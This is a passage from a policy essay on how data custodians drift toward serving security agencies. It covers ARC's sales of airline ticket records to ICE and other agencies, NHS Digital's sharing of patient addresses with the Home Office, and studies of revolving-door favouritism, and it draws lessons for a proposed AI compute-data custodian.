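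*ARC sells airline ticket records to ICE and others* (2025), a post on the blog PapersPlease.org, explains how ARC passes fares from travel agencies such as Expedia to airlines. Reservation systems report the agencies' sales to ARC every day. Once a week, ARC withdraws what each agency owes from the agency's bank account and pays each airline its share. ARC also receives a copy of every ticket, with the fare, taxes and form of payment, so that airlines can check that the agency charged the right price. It keeps the copies for several years in case of disputes over refunds or card payments.

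US travel agencies sold $10.2 billion of air tickets in September 2026, according to Airlines Reporting Corporation's *U.S. Travel Agency Air Ticket Sales Surpass $10 Billion in September 2026* (2026).

Nine airlines own ARC: United, American, Delta, Southwest, JetBlue, Alaska, Air Canada, Air France and Lufthansa. Each has a seat on the board, according to a letter from four members of Congress that Senator Wyden's office (2025) published. More than 200 other airlines settle tickets through ARC but own no part of it. Travel agencies must report to ARC but do not control it, much like the brokers who report to the stock-trading audit trail.

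### What the agencies bought

ARC says it set up its Travel Intelligence Program after the attacks of September 2001. The fullest official description comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who are in the country illegally and investigates cross-border crime. ICE's *Sole Source Justification* (2025) explains why the agency would buy from ARC without inviting other bids. Analysts could search by passenger name or credit card number and had "unrestricted access to all sold ticket databases". The results included full itineraries and payment details. Agencies could also set up recurring searches that alerted them when a matching ticket was sold.

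Counts of the records differ. ICE cited more than one billion, covering 39 months of past and future travel. ARC's figure, which the members of Congress used, was about 722 million ticket transactions. 404 Media's *Airlines Sell 5 Billion Plane Ticket Records to the Government* describes a contract that lists five billion. One ticket can cover several flights, which might explain part of the gap. The database left out tickets that passengers bought directly from an airline, which were about half of the total.

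The government already received a good deal of information about air travellers. The table, based mostly on the PapersPlease.org post, compares ARC's data with two existing sources.

| | Secure Flight | Airlines' reservation records | ARC's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Within the US | To, from or over the US | Any flight sold by a US travel agency, even between two foreign countries |
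| Recipient | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Agencies that paid |
| Timing | 72 hours before departure | 72 hours before departure | About a day after the sale, which may be months before the flight |
| Retention | Supposedly deleted after the flight unless the passenger looks suspicious | Kept in a lifetime file on each traveller | 39 months searchable |

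ARC therefore offered agencies a longer view in both directions, in one standard format.

Access to the records was also cheap. CBP paid $11,025 at first and another $6,847.50 to extend the contract for a year, according to FlyerTalk's *New Documents Shows CBP Bought Flyer Data for $11,025*. Malwarebytes' *Airline data broker selling 5 billion passenger records to US government* reports that the Secret Service agreed to pay $885,000 for access through 2028. The news site The Lever, in an article republished by Truthout as *Airlines Collect Passenger Data and Sell It to ICE, Other Federal Agencies*, found that ARC received about $700,000 from federal contracts in 2024 and at least $600,000 in the first months of 2025. The earliest contract it found was with the Defense Department in 2017.

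Other buyers included the State Department, the IRS and the SEC. The FBI sometimes got records without paying for them. The members of Congress cited FBI documents showing that ARC had run searches in response to written requests, without a subpoena or court order.

*Major airlines may have been secretly selling your flight data to DHS* (Kilander, 2025) reports that ARC's contract barred CBP from naming ARC or its staff as the source of the data unless a court order or subpoena required it. ARC itself wanted its role kept from the public, whereas secrecy at SWIFT mainly served the Treasury.

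### From a procurement notice to the end of the programme

The secrecy failed because ICE published its justification for the purchase on a government contracting website in May 2025, where Katya Schwenk, a reporter at The Lever, found it. When The Lever contacted the nine owners, United referred questions to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, CBP, the TSA and the Secret Service. The other eight did not reply.

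The news site 404 Media then obtained more documents through freedom of information requests. Its article *Airlines Don't Want You to Know They Sold Your Flight Data* revealed the clause about the source in June, and the contract mentioning five billion records followed in September. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said he had turned to the airlines because ARC had refused to answer Congress's questions.

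On 17 November Wyden and three other members of Congress, two of them Republicans, asked the airlines' chief executives to stop the sales. They called the airlines "directly responsible", whether the airlines had approved the programme or failed to stop it. They also disclosed that the IRS had bought access without first carrying out the privacy assessment that federal law requires. The IRS's lawyers had not considered whether it needed a warrant, although the agency had promised in 2021 to review new tools of this kind.

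ARC's chief executive, Lauri Reishus, replied the next day that the programme was ending that year. She wrote that it was "no longer aligned with ARC's core goals of serving the travel industry", according to 404 Media's *Airlines Will Shut Down Program That Sold Your Flights Records to Government* (2025). Some coverage credited the 17 November letter, but it cannot have caused the decision, because ARC had already told customers about it on 12 November. Six months of press reports and Wyden's earlier questions are a more likely cause.

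A second PapersPlease.org post, *Airlines Reporting Corp. says it’s ending sales of ticket data to police* (2025), offers another explanation. Foreign airlines that use ARC may have feared questions from privacy regulators at home. ARC could not risk annoying these airlines, because they can bypass it by settling directly with large travel agencies. This is a guess, but it would explain why ARC gave up the programme so readily when Congress had no evident power to make it stop.

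### The demand for travel records after 2025

The agencies still wanted the data. Mother Jones' *DHS Wants to Build a System to Surveil Americans’ Travel Records* (2026) reports that the Secret Service asked companies whether they could supply names, flight numbers and forms of payment from online ticket sellers in near real time. The new tool would replace "an existing commercial database", apparently ARC's. The Secret Service stressed that it was only asking for information and not yet buying anything. Wilkinson's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026) reports that ICE gave the data company Thomson Reuters a disputed surveillance contract in September 2026.

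ICE also got passenger data from the TSA, which it did not need to pay. According to a Reuters investigation cited in 444.hu's *Az Egyesült Államok közlekedési hatósága utasadatokat adott át az ICE-nak* (2026), the TSA gave ICE details of more than 31,000 travellers, which led to more than 800 arrests by February 2026. The data came from Secure Flight, which the government created to check passengers against terrorism watchlists, so records in government custody were also used beyond their original purpose.

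Passengers have had little help from the law. A proposed class action accuses ARC and TD Bank, which processed payments, of breaking a statute that limits government access to financial records. View from the Wing's *Airlines Secretly Sold Your Travel And Payment Data To The IRS* casts doubt on whether the statute applies, because it covers records held by financial institutions and the agencies bought ARC's records, not the bank's.

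The Transportation Department has had sole authority over airlines' privacy practices for more than 40 years. In August 2026, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown wrote that the department had never taken an enforcement action on privacy, and they asked Congress's audit office to investigate (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers seek probe into US failure to enforce airline passenger privacy rules*).

### Lawful purchase and security use

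ARC told 404 Media that the programme had bipartisan support and had "likely contributed" to catching traffickers, money launderers and terrorists. ICE gave a similar list of uses. A good practical argument supports these claims. An investigator who has a suspected trafficker's credit card number may not know which of 240 airlines to ask, and the suspect may have flown before they all answer subpoenas. A single search of ARC's database could show where and when the suspect was going to fly, weeks in advance.

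The sales may also have been legal. Even PapersPlease.org, one of ARC's harshest critics, accepts that the programme may not have violated any US law. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the government generally needs no warrant for domestic airline data.

But Laperruque added that agencies are still supposed to use a legal process with independent oversight, which limits them to records that support an investigation. Agencies needed a subpoena or court order to get the record of a ticket bought directly from an airline, but only a contract with ARC if the same seat was bought through Expedia. The seller's compliance with the law is also little evidence that the buyer complied, since the IRS was missing a privacy assessment. Security drift includes access that the law permits but does not require, and no law required ARC to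 offer these searches.

The evidence of security benefits is thin. ARC's claim that the programme "likely contributed" is weak for one that ran for about two decades, and ARC gave no cases or numbers to support it. The European reviews of the SWIFT transfers at least included counts of leads and samples of searches. The programme had also spread well beyond counterterrorism, where it began. 404 Media's *The SEC Bought Airline Data to Monitor Flights Worldwide* reports that even the SEC arranged for up to 25 daily searches for new tickets for named people.

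The argument about the card number supports fast searches, but ARC could have run those itself. An agency could have sent ARC a subpoena with the number and received only the matching tickets. This would have slowed the investigator somewhat, and it would have been a greater loss for an agency looking for suspicious patterns without a named suspect. However, someone outside the agency would have seen each request.

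ARC might defend the secrecy clause by arguing that criminals who knew about the database would book directly with an airline. That concern is reasonable, but ICE cannot have been very worried about it, since the agency named ARC and described the search functions in a public notice.

### Why the owners had no reason to refuse

ARC held the commercial secrets of competing airlines and travel agencies, and according to PapersPlease.org it designed its security rules to protect those secrets, not passengers' privacy. United's director on ARC's board would have objected if ARC had sold United's sales figures to Delta, but no director represented the passengers whose names ARC sold to ICE.

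Passengers also could not easily object. Edward Hasbrouck, an expert on travel privacy, told The Lever that he had never seen ARC mentioned in an airline's or travel agency's privacy policy. 404 Media's *How to Opt-Out of Airlines Selling Your Travel Data to the Government* found that passengers could opt out of the sales, but few knew about them.

Passengers who knew about ARC could avoid it by buying directly from an airline, but the members of Congress pointed out that direct sales are the most profitable for airlines. ARC's airline owners therefore stood to earn more from customers who left the travel agencies, whereas the technology companies Rozenshtein describes resisted surveillance partly because they might lose customers over it.

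The income probably mattered less than the fact that nobody had a reason to refuse. At the September 2026 rate, travel agencies sell $700,000 of tickets in about three minutes. ARC passes nearly all of that money on to airlines, so the comparison exaggerates its wealth, but the federal contracts were clearly a sideline. PapersPlease.org suggests that the programme may have begun as a way to cover the cost of answering police requests.

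ARC's programme fits the definition of security drift. Travel agencies supplied the tickets so that ARC could settle payments, and ARC sold security agencies access to search them for other purposes. The term "capture" does not apply, because ARC is a private company without a public mandate. It is not clear whether an agency or ARC first proposed the programme.

### Cloud customers in the passengers' place

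Suppose five AI developers owned a compute-data custodian. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would hold the owners' secrets alongside records of their customers. The owners would write strict rules for their secrets, but an intelligence agency would mostly want the customer records. It might offer to pay for a searchable list of everyone who rents more than a certain number of chips.

Large cloud customers would be harder to ignore than airline passengers. A bank or a foreign ministry has lawyers, reads its contracts and can switch providers, so the developers would have a commercial reason to protect it. That incentive would weaken if every provider had to report to the same custodian, because switching would no longer help. It would also do little to protect a small start-up, or a person who uses an AI model through someone else's app and has never heard of the company that supplies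 the computing.

The money could also matter more to a compute-data custodian. If its budget were $10 million, like that of NIST's testing centre, contracts worth $700,000 would provide 7% of its income. That would be enough to pay several employees, whose jobs would then depend on continuing the sales.

The members of Congress asked the airlines to have ARC release records only when legally compelled, except in emergencies. A custodian's charter could include the same rule, ban sales and forbid contracts that hide the custodian's name. The people in the records would also need a way to enforce these rules, such as a right to sue, because the owners might be content to let the custodian break them.

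However, such a charter would bind only the custodian. The cloud providers would keep their own copies and could sell those. Wyden wants to ban the government from buying Americans' flight records, which would cover every seller. A similar law for compute records would stop an agency from switching to another seller, as the Secret Service seemed to be trying to do in 2026.

Neither rule would stop an employee from selling records privately. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was paying at least 19 airline employees for passengers' details, some of them supplied almost daily, and a 2024 review found that such payments were continuing, according to Senator Wyden's office (2026). The airlines' boards did not have to approve the payments. To catch private sales, a custodian would have to log every staff search and have someone outside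 the employees' department check which customers they looked up.

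## England's health data body, insurers and immigration enforcement

Unlike ARC, the body that held England's national health records was public, and the law required it to have regard to patients' privacy. It got into trouble twice, first for releasing data to outside organisations, including insurers, and then for helping the Home Office find patients' addresses for immigration enforcement. The second case involved border enforcement rather than an intelligence service, but the definition of security drift covers both.

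England's health data body began in 2005 as the NHS Information Centre. In 2013 the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) replaced it, with many of the same staff and contracts. HSCIC became NHS Digital in 2016, and in 2023 the government merged it into NHS England, which runs the health service.

### Hospital records and the insurers

The Information Centre published most of its data as statistics. It could also release records about individual patients to organisations that had a legal basis and signed an agreement on how they would use the data. These records usually left out names and addresses, but someone might still identify a patient by combining the records with other data.

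In early 2014 NHS England was preparing care.data, which would copy information from patients' GP records into a national database run by HSCIC. Then it emerged that the Information Centre had released data to a body of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. Many people wrongly concluded that insurers could easily get hold of personal medical records. After MPs raised concerns, HSCIC's board asked one of its own directors, working with the accounting firm PwC, to review eight years of releases. The result was Partridge (2014), *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*.

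The review counted 3,059 releases between April 2005 and March 2013. Universities received 879, the health department and the NHS 827, and companies 588. In two cases nobody could say who had received the data. PwC thought one set had probably gone to a nurse doing research, but Partridge replied that the system was never meant to rely on that kind of uncertainty.

PwC examined about a tenth of the releases closely. A contractor, Northgate, had handled the release of hospital records until 2009, and PwC could not find the required approval for any of the Northgate releases it sampled. Record-keeping improved after the Information Centre took over, but about 10% of the later sample still lacked full records. Nine research projects were receiving data on deaths without the necessary legal clearance. Three reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held data under agreements that ran until 2015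 and 2016. HSCIC asked them to delete it before a new law restricted such data to purposes that benefit health and care.

The failings look more like carelessness than a drift toward industry's interests. PwC found no misconduct by staff and did not consider the failings systemic. The campaign group medConfidential disagreed in *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014), and the missing Northgate approvals support its view. But there is no evidence that insurers pressed the Information Centre to relax its rules. PwC might not have found such evidence even if it had once existed, because so many decisions went unrecorded.

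HSCIC began publishing a quarterly register of who had received data, for what purpose and on what legal basis. It also reissued its agreements and put patients' representatives on the committee that oversaw releases, according to its *Review of data releases made by the NHS Information Centre*. Partridge wanted HSCIC to go further and find a way for outsiders to analyse data without taking copies.

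These reforms did not save care.data. NHS England postponed it, planned to restart with about 100 GP surgeries, and abandoned it in 2016. HSCIC became NHS Digital the same year. medConfidential's *note to the NHS tech review* (2020) attributes the new name largely to the blame HSCIC had taken for NHS England's failures over care.data.

### Tracing requests from the Home Office

The addresses came from a different part of the organisation, the National Back Office in Southport, which manages NHS numbers and makes sure that doctors have the right patient's file. It also helps police, courts and immigration officials trace people, though it does not give police or immigration officials clinical information.

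Partridge's review also covered tracing requests from law enforcement agencies. They made 28,744 requests between 2008 and 2013, and 59% of the successful traces still on record were for the UK Border Agency. The police had to show that they needed the information for the most serious crimes, whereas the Border Agency could get it for immigration offences. Partridge did not object to this difference. He recommended that HSCIC keep publishing the number of requests.

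HSCIC's chair, Kingsley Manning, was more worried. He later described his dispute with the Home Office in an interview reported in Kirby (2017), *NHS pressured to reveal confidential patient data by Home Office*. He said fairly junior officials would phone and ask for someone's details on their own authority. When he questioned the legal basis, the Home Office replied that taxpayers had paid for the data and that tracing illegal immigrants was a manifesto commitment. It said it would take the matter to the prime minister's office if he refused to cooperate. He also said officials threatened to label HSCIC an "insufficient partner".

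This is one man's account, given after he had left. But HSJ's *Agreement between Home Office and NHS Digital to trace illegal immigrants* reports that in April 2015 he told his board that the sharing needed "a maximum transparency approach", so he was already concerned about it while in the job. He resigned in February 2016.

By then HSCIC had asked Maria Goddard, a health economist on its board, to review the tracing service. Her team sent out 70 surveys and received 60 replies, but twice cancelled a workshop with outside groups after the 2015 election interrupted its plans. The National AIDS Trust complained that it and 18 other organisations had been promised involvement that never happened. NHS Digital said the review had found an appropriate legal basis for all the traces. The review also recommended a written procedure, and the Home Office, the health department and NHS Digital agreed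 one that took effect on 1 January 2017.

The agreement let the Home Office ask for a person's last known address if it suspected an immigration offence and had lost contact. In the first eleven months of 2016, before the agreement took effect, the Home Office made 8,127 requests, which led to 5,854 people being traced, according to Doctors of the World (2017), a medical charity. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that NHS Digital rejected 69 of 2,244 requests in autumn 2016, or about 3%. NHS Digital became somewhat stricter under the agreement, rejecting 145 of 1,424 requests, or about 10%, for breaches of procedure from April to June 2017, according to UKAuthority's *Latest register shows Home Office is failing to follow correct procedures*.

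### A lawful choice

Parliament's health committee questioned NHS Digital's leaders twice in early 2018. The leaders' main defence was section 261(5) of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which permits disclosure in connection with a crime and does not specify that the crime must be serious. They also relied on a Court of Appeal judgment that treated addresses as among the less private parts of a patient's information.

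Noel Gordon, by then NHS Digital's chair, called sharing the data an obligation. Sarah Wollaston, who chaired the Health and Social Care Committee, corrected him in its *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing* (2018). The act allowed NHS Digital to disclose data but did not require it to. Sarah Wilkinson, NHS Digital's chief executive, had already told the committee that it could stop if it decided that sharing was no longer in the public interest.

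The real decision was therefore the public interest test, which NHS Digital had applied once to the whole category of suspected immigration offenders. Wilkinson explained in the Health Committee's *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing between NHS Digital and the Home Office* (2018) that clerks then checked whether each request met the criteria. More than 99% of the Home Office requests that NHS Digital fulfilled were in this category.

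NHS Digital also demanded much stronger evidence of harm from sharing data than of harm from uncontrolled immigration. Doctors of the World described pregnant patients too frightened to see a GP, and Public Health England, the government's public health agency, called the sharing "concerning". NHS Digital replied that nobody had robust statistical evidence of the effect. That was true, but people hiding from the authorities are hard to survey. When Paul Williams, a GP on the committee, asked whether NHS Digital had required similar statistics on the harm done by uncontrolled immigration, Gordon did not say that it had.

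The benefits were also hard to measure. Of about 6,000 requests in 2015–16, only 195 produced information that differed from what the Home Office already had, and officials could not say how many of those led to any action. They reasonably argued that confirming an old address was also useful, but they had no figures for that either.

The public was less hostile to the arrangement than the committee was. In a poll for NHS Digital, 71% accepted sharing addresses for immigration enforcement, though 96% thought the NHS should treat their addresses as confidential. The poll arrived two days before the March hearing, too late to have influenced the original decision.

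### Why the new controls did not apply

By 2018 NHS Digital had an independent panel, IGARD, that advised it on the law and ethics of releasing data. The panel never considered the Home Office agreement. Wilkinson said the panel's remit covered researchers and local authorities but not sharing within central government, and it also had a backlog of research requests. She did not believe NHS Digital had consulted any outside medical ethicists.

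| | Researcher's request for patient data | Home Office request for an address |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined it | Independent advisers | Clerks at the National Back Office |
| What they considered | The intended use, the law and ethics | Whether the request met set criteria |
| Public interest | Weighed for the particular use | Decided in advance for the whole category |
| Entry in the public register | Recipient, purpose, type of data and legal basis | Included in a total |

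The first scandal involved outside organisations, so HSCIC built its strongest controls around outside applicants. The Home Office was part of the government and had been receiving traces for years. The reforms strengthened its access, because Partridge's findings led to Goddard's review, which led to the written agreement. Ian Andrews, a director of NHS Digital, told MPs that the agreement only codified an existing process and that consulting on it would not have been appropriate. However, drafting the agreement was also an opportunity to review whether the process should continue.

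A compute-data custodian could make the same mistake if a release committee reviewed requests from academics and companies while a liaison officer handled those from ministries. The committee would need authority over every recipient, including those that had access before the committee existed.

Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, advised the health service on confidentiality and was outside both NHS Digital and the Home Office. Her representative told MPs that the agreement did not reflect the high threshold in doctors' and NHS guidance, and that extending the same approach to other crimes could damage trust in the whole health service. Caldicott had learned of a review of the agreement from a notice on NHS Digital's website. She could object, but the agreement gave her no role in approving requests.

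The public register was more useful because it gave journalists and campaigners regular figures to question, though it did not stop any request. Manning recalled that the Home Office had been "pretty upset" at the idea of publishing the figures.

### Parliament forces a retreat

On 15 April 2018 the committee reported that NHS Digital's leadership had "not been sufficiently robust in upholding the interests of patients" or in keeping its independence from government, and asked a second time that the sharing stop (Health and Social Care Committee, *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing between NHS Digital and the Home Office*). The next day NHS Digital (2018) said it would consider the report carefully, but maintained that the sharing was lawful and in the public interest.

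Ministers gave way before NHS Digital did. MPs from several parties, including Wollaston, had proposed amending a data protection bill to restore the serious-crime threshold. On 9 May a minister, Margot James, announced that the agreement would change immediately, so that the Home Office could trace only missing people whose welfare was at risk and people it was considering deporting over serious crime. She estimated that this would exclude more than 90% of the requests NHS Digital had been granting, according to the copy of the debate in Parallel Parliament's *3rd reading* (2018). The Register's *UK Home Office tiptoes back from slurping immigrants' NHS files* (2018) pointed out that the new terms could still cover someone whom officials considered a security risk but no court had convicted.

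The three parties withdrew the agreement on 9 November 2018. The Home Office said that month that a new one was being prepared. It could still ask for an address to protect someone's welfare, but it received no addresses on those grounds between the withdrawal and 30 November 2023, according to NHS England's *National Back Office for the Personal Demographics Service*.

Under the four-part test, this was security drift. NHS Digital told the public that it used patient data only for the good of health and care, yet it gave the Home Office addresses that the law did not require it to hand over. It is less clear whether this was capture. If Manning's account is accurate, the Home Office deliberately used political pressure to keep its access. But the practice was older than HSCIC, so officials were defending an existing arrangement more than bringing about a shift. They could also claim to be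 carrying out an elected government's policy, though that claim is weaker because Parliament had not voted for the sharing and ministers backed down when MPs were about to vote on limiting it.

### The merger into NHS England

The government decided in 2021 to merge NHS Digital into NHS England, so that one national body would run the health service's data and technology. In March 2022 Manning called this a "retrograde step", according to IAPP's *Former NHS Digital chairman says merger with NHS England puts patient data* (2022). He argued that the merger would make it harder for people to ask how their data were being used, at a time when the government wanted looser limits on patient data.

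NHS Digital's independence was already limited before the merger. The health secretary appointed its board, and Gordon also sat on NHS England's board. In 2018, despite their formal independence, NHS Digital's leaders defended the Home Office agreement until ministers abandoned it.

As chair of a separate body, Manning could still ask another department for its legal basis and have his own board commission a review. The head of a data division inside NHS England would have to raise such objections through managers who have other business with the government. The merger also removed the separation between the custodian and one of its largest users. NHS England had designed care.data and needed HSCIC to run the database, but after 2023 it held the data itself.

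In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department, which would bring the records under a minister's direct control. By June 2026 the two organisations already shared senior staff. The witness list for the House of Commons' *Federated Data Platform* (2026), a hearing on a system for connecting NHS data, names one official as head of data and technology for both.

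There is no public evidence that the merger reopened the Home Office's old route to addresses. NHS England still published the tracing register for May 2026, with separate figures for the police, the National Crime Agency and the Home Office. If the health department takes over the records, it will also decide whether to keep publishing those figures.

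## Staffing rules and the evidence on revolving doors

People may favour an organisation they used to work for or hope to join. This worry arose with UNSCOM's borrowed technicians, the former intelligence officers at SWIFT's auditor and the Anthropic researcher who briefly ran NIST's testing centre. The usual response is a rule about hiring or leaving. Economists have tested for this favouritism in several professions, and their results conflict.

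An auditor who wants a job at an AI company could improve her chances by being lenient if the company hires former overseers for favours and contacts. If it hires them for expertise, she could do better by being strict, because finding a well-hidden training run takes skill that the company might want for itself. Staff might also make the rules complicated so that their knowledge of them is worth more when they leave. At a custodian, this could produce a classification manual that only the staff who wrote it understand.

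### Lawyers and credit analysts

Some of the evidence that officials bound for industry are stricter comes from the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher beforehand. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with median specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had cases with 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include SEC charges against the chief executive. However, among lawyers bound for specialist firms, those based in Washington and those joining firms with many SEC alumni were more lenient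 on some measures.

These figures cover only cases that the SEC had decided to file. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues could test that earlier stage only indirectly, by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. They found that the outcomes were no different.

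Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the companies they rate often hire their analysts. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, but not those of the other companies they covered.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found signs that rating analysts win jobs at investment banks both by showing skill and by favoring a future employer. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of complex securities between 2000 and 2009, and measured their accuracy by how few corrections a separate Moody's team later made. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. The prospect of such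 a job also seems to have made analysts work harder, since a one-standard-deviation rise in their chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. But analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were also more likely to end up at that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts' ratings of a future employer's securities got worse in their last year at Moody's.

### Patent examiners, bank supervisors and federal payrolls

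The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patent examiners, many of whom leave the US patent office to join the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about a million decisions to the examiners' later careers. Within each technical unit, the office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents were also worse, receiving 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. By comparison, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the credit-rating inflation that Cornaggia and colleagues found as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

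Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners favoured their future employers simply because they had come to admire firms that sent good applications. They found that examiners also favoured other firms in the same postcode as the eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the firm that hired them. Examiners were also more lenient in years when firms were hiring many of them. Both patterns suggest that examiners were trying to improve their chances of being hired.

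Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found a different pattern in bank supervision. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, they collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency. This counts against a widespread exchange of favours, but Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is crude. It compares whole states and years, so it could easily miss individual supervisors who went easy on a particular bank.

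*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines how the prospect of outside jobs affects officials still in government. For a year after leaving, senior US officials may not contact their old agency on a new employer's behalf. The rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so officials who want to keep that option have a reason to stay just below it. Payroll records of 22 million federal employees showed unusual clusters under the threshold at 33 agencies. From these, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff at the affected agencies respond to the incentive and give up about $6,400 in pay. Those agencies also issued fewer and less burdensome rules, though they differ from other agencies in many ways.

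The SEC provides a better test because the rule did not cover it until after 2013. Clustering appeared there only once the rule applied. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose job prospects outside government had just worsened, then took more enforcement action. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026), an October preprint, treats the payroll findings as direct evidence that the prospect of future jobs influences regulators while they are still in government.

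### Who sees good work

The two SEC studies can be reconciled because deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed after filing a case, whereas the payroll study measured how much enforcement they undertook. A lawyer could bring few cases and fight all of them hard. A custodian would be more exposed to capture before any case begins, because a misclassified run that nobody questions leaves nothing to study.

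Strictness helps a career only if future employers can see it. Moody's corrections to its ratings gave banks a rough record of which analysts had been right. Kempf told ProMarket that her results might not carry over to public-sector jobs where individual performance is less visible. A patent law firm sees the examiner's name on every decision, but the supervisor's review is usually cursory, so the firm is often the only one to notice when an examiner does it a favour.

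A compute auditor would be closer to a patent examiner than to a credit analyst. Among developers, only the one she audited would know exactly what she had missed or let pass, because the findings would be confidential. To give strict staff evidence of their good work, a custodian could back-check their figures for hours and hardware, as in Gujarat, and let them take a certified accuracy score to their next employer.

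The number of potential employers matters too. Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts favoured only the companies they later joined, but patent examiners also showed some favouritism toward other firms that might have hired them. If five developers offer most of the well-paid jobs, an auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with all five.

People who arrive from industry seem to cause fewer problems, with some exceptions. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. But *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Kubic and Toynbee on accountants who joined the SEC from audit firms. These accountants were less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts if their old firm had audited the company, even though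 they had nothing to gain. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described. The bias faded over several years at the SEC, so a custodian might reasonably hire an engineer from OpenAI but keep her away from OpenAI's records for the first few years.

### Intelligence careers and security clearances

There appears to be no comparable study of people who move between oversight bodies and intelligence agencies. The patent study needed public records of who decided each application and which firm each examiner joined, and intelligence agencies publish nothing similar. The cases of UNSCOM and SWIFT's auditor show how such ties can arise, but not how often they change decisions.

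A former NSA analyst at a custodian might treat an agency's request as routine without expecting any reward, much as the SEC's accountants overlooked their old firms' errors. The experience could also help the custodian, because someone who has written such requests may be good at spotting one that is too broad. Without data, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

A security clearance gives the government influence over people who have never worked for an intelligence agency. Suppose an analyst needs one to read secret tips about undeclared data centres, and she keeps objecting to requests for customer records. If the government withdraws her clearance, she loses that part of her job and probably any chance of working for other employers that require one. The government doesn't have to threaten her openly for this to put pressure on her. A developer, by contrast, can offer or refuse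 only its own jobs.

Vetting still has a purpose, because foreign intelligence services would try to place people in a body that holds several AI companies' secrets. A custodian could run its own background checks for most posts and limit the number that need a government clearance. Its contracts could promise anyone who lost a clearance another post at the same pay. It could also report every clearance refusal to an outside overseer, who could not restore the clearance but might notice if refusals fell mostly on staff who had turned down requests.

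Some people have ties to both AI developers and security agencies. Paul Nakasone led the NSA until early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board later that year. OpenAI had good reason to want him, since foreign intelligence services may try to steal its models and he knows how such services work. There is no public evidence that he has used the seat to help the NSA.

Someone with similar ties to both the NSA and OpenAI could still be a difficult appointment for a custodian. A conflict-of-interest form would have to cover both security agencies and AI companies to identify both ties. The custodian would then have to keep that person away from OpenAI's records and from any request by an intelligence agency, which might leave too few duties to justify filling a senior job.

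### Competing with AI companies for staff

A custodian would need staff who can read training code and judge what an experiment was for. Most of these people could work for an AI company, and the custodian would also compete for them with METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models. As a nonprofit, METR can set its own salaries, while government bodies usually must follow public pay scales.

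Budgets also limit hiring. If each researcher cost a hypothetical $500,000 a year, the US testing centre's $10 million budget would pay for 20 researchers and nothing else. The British institute, with about eight times the money, could employ about 160.

Pay gaps smaller than those in AI already make it hard for government agencies to keep staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while patent attorneys can start at up to $160,000, and they name pay as a main cause of the patent office's high turnover. Among bank regulators, 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and better-educated regulators left sooner. If each group left at a constant annual rate, about 4% of the earlier group and 14% of the later group left each year.

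Rules that reduce pay can drive out the people an overseer most wants to keep. In the early 2000s, US regulators tried to make stock analysts more independent by barring investment banks from paying them out of deal-making income. *Regulations and brain drain* (2019) found that top-ranked analysts at these banks then became more likely to leave the profession or go to work for investors.

### Cooling-off periods

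A short ban removes only a small part of the temptation. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a developer would pay an auditor $300,000 a year more than the custodian does, and that she expects to work for another five years. She would earn an extra $1.5 million by moving at once, and still $1.2 million if she had to wait a year.

The measured effects of the federal rule are small too. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll results to model what would happen if Congress changed it:

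| Change to the one-year rule | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Falls by 0.5% | Falls by 0.13% |
| Abolish it | Rises by 1.7% | Rises by 0.2% |

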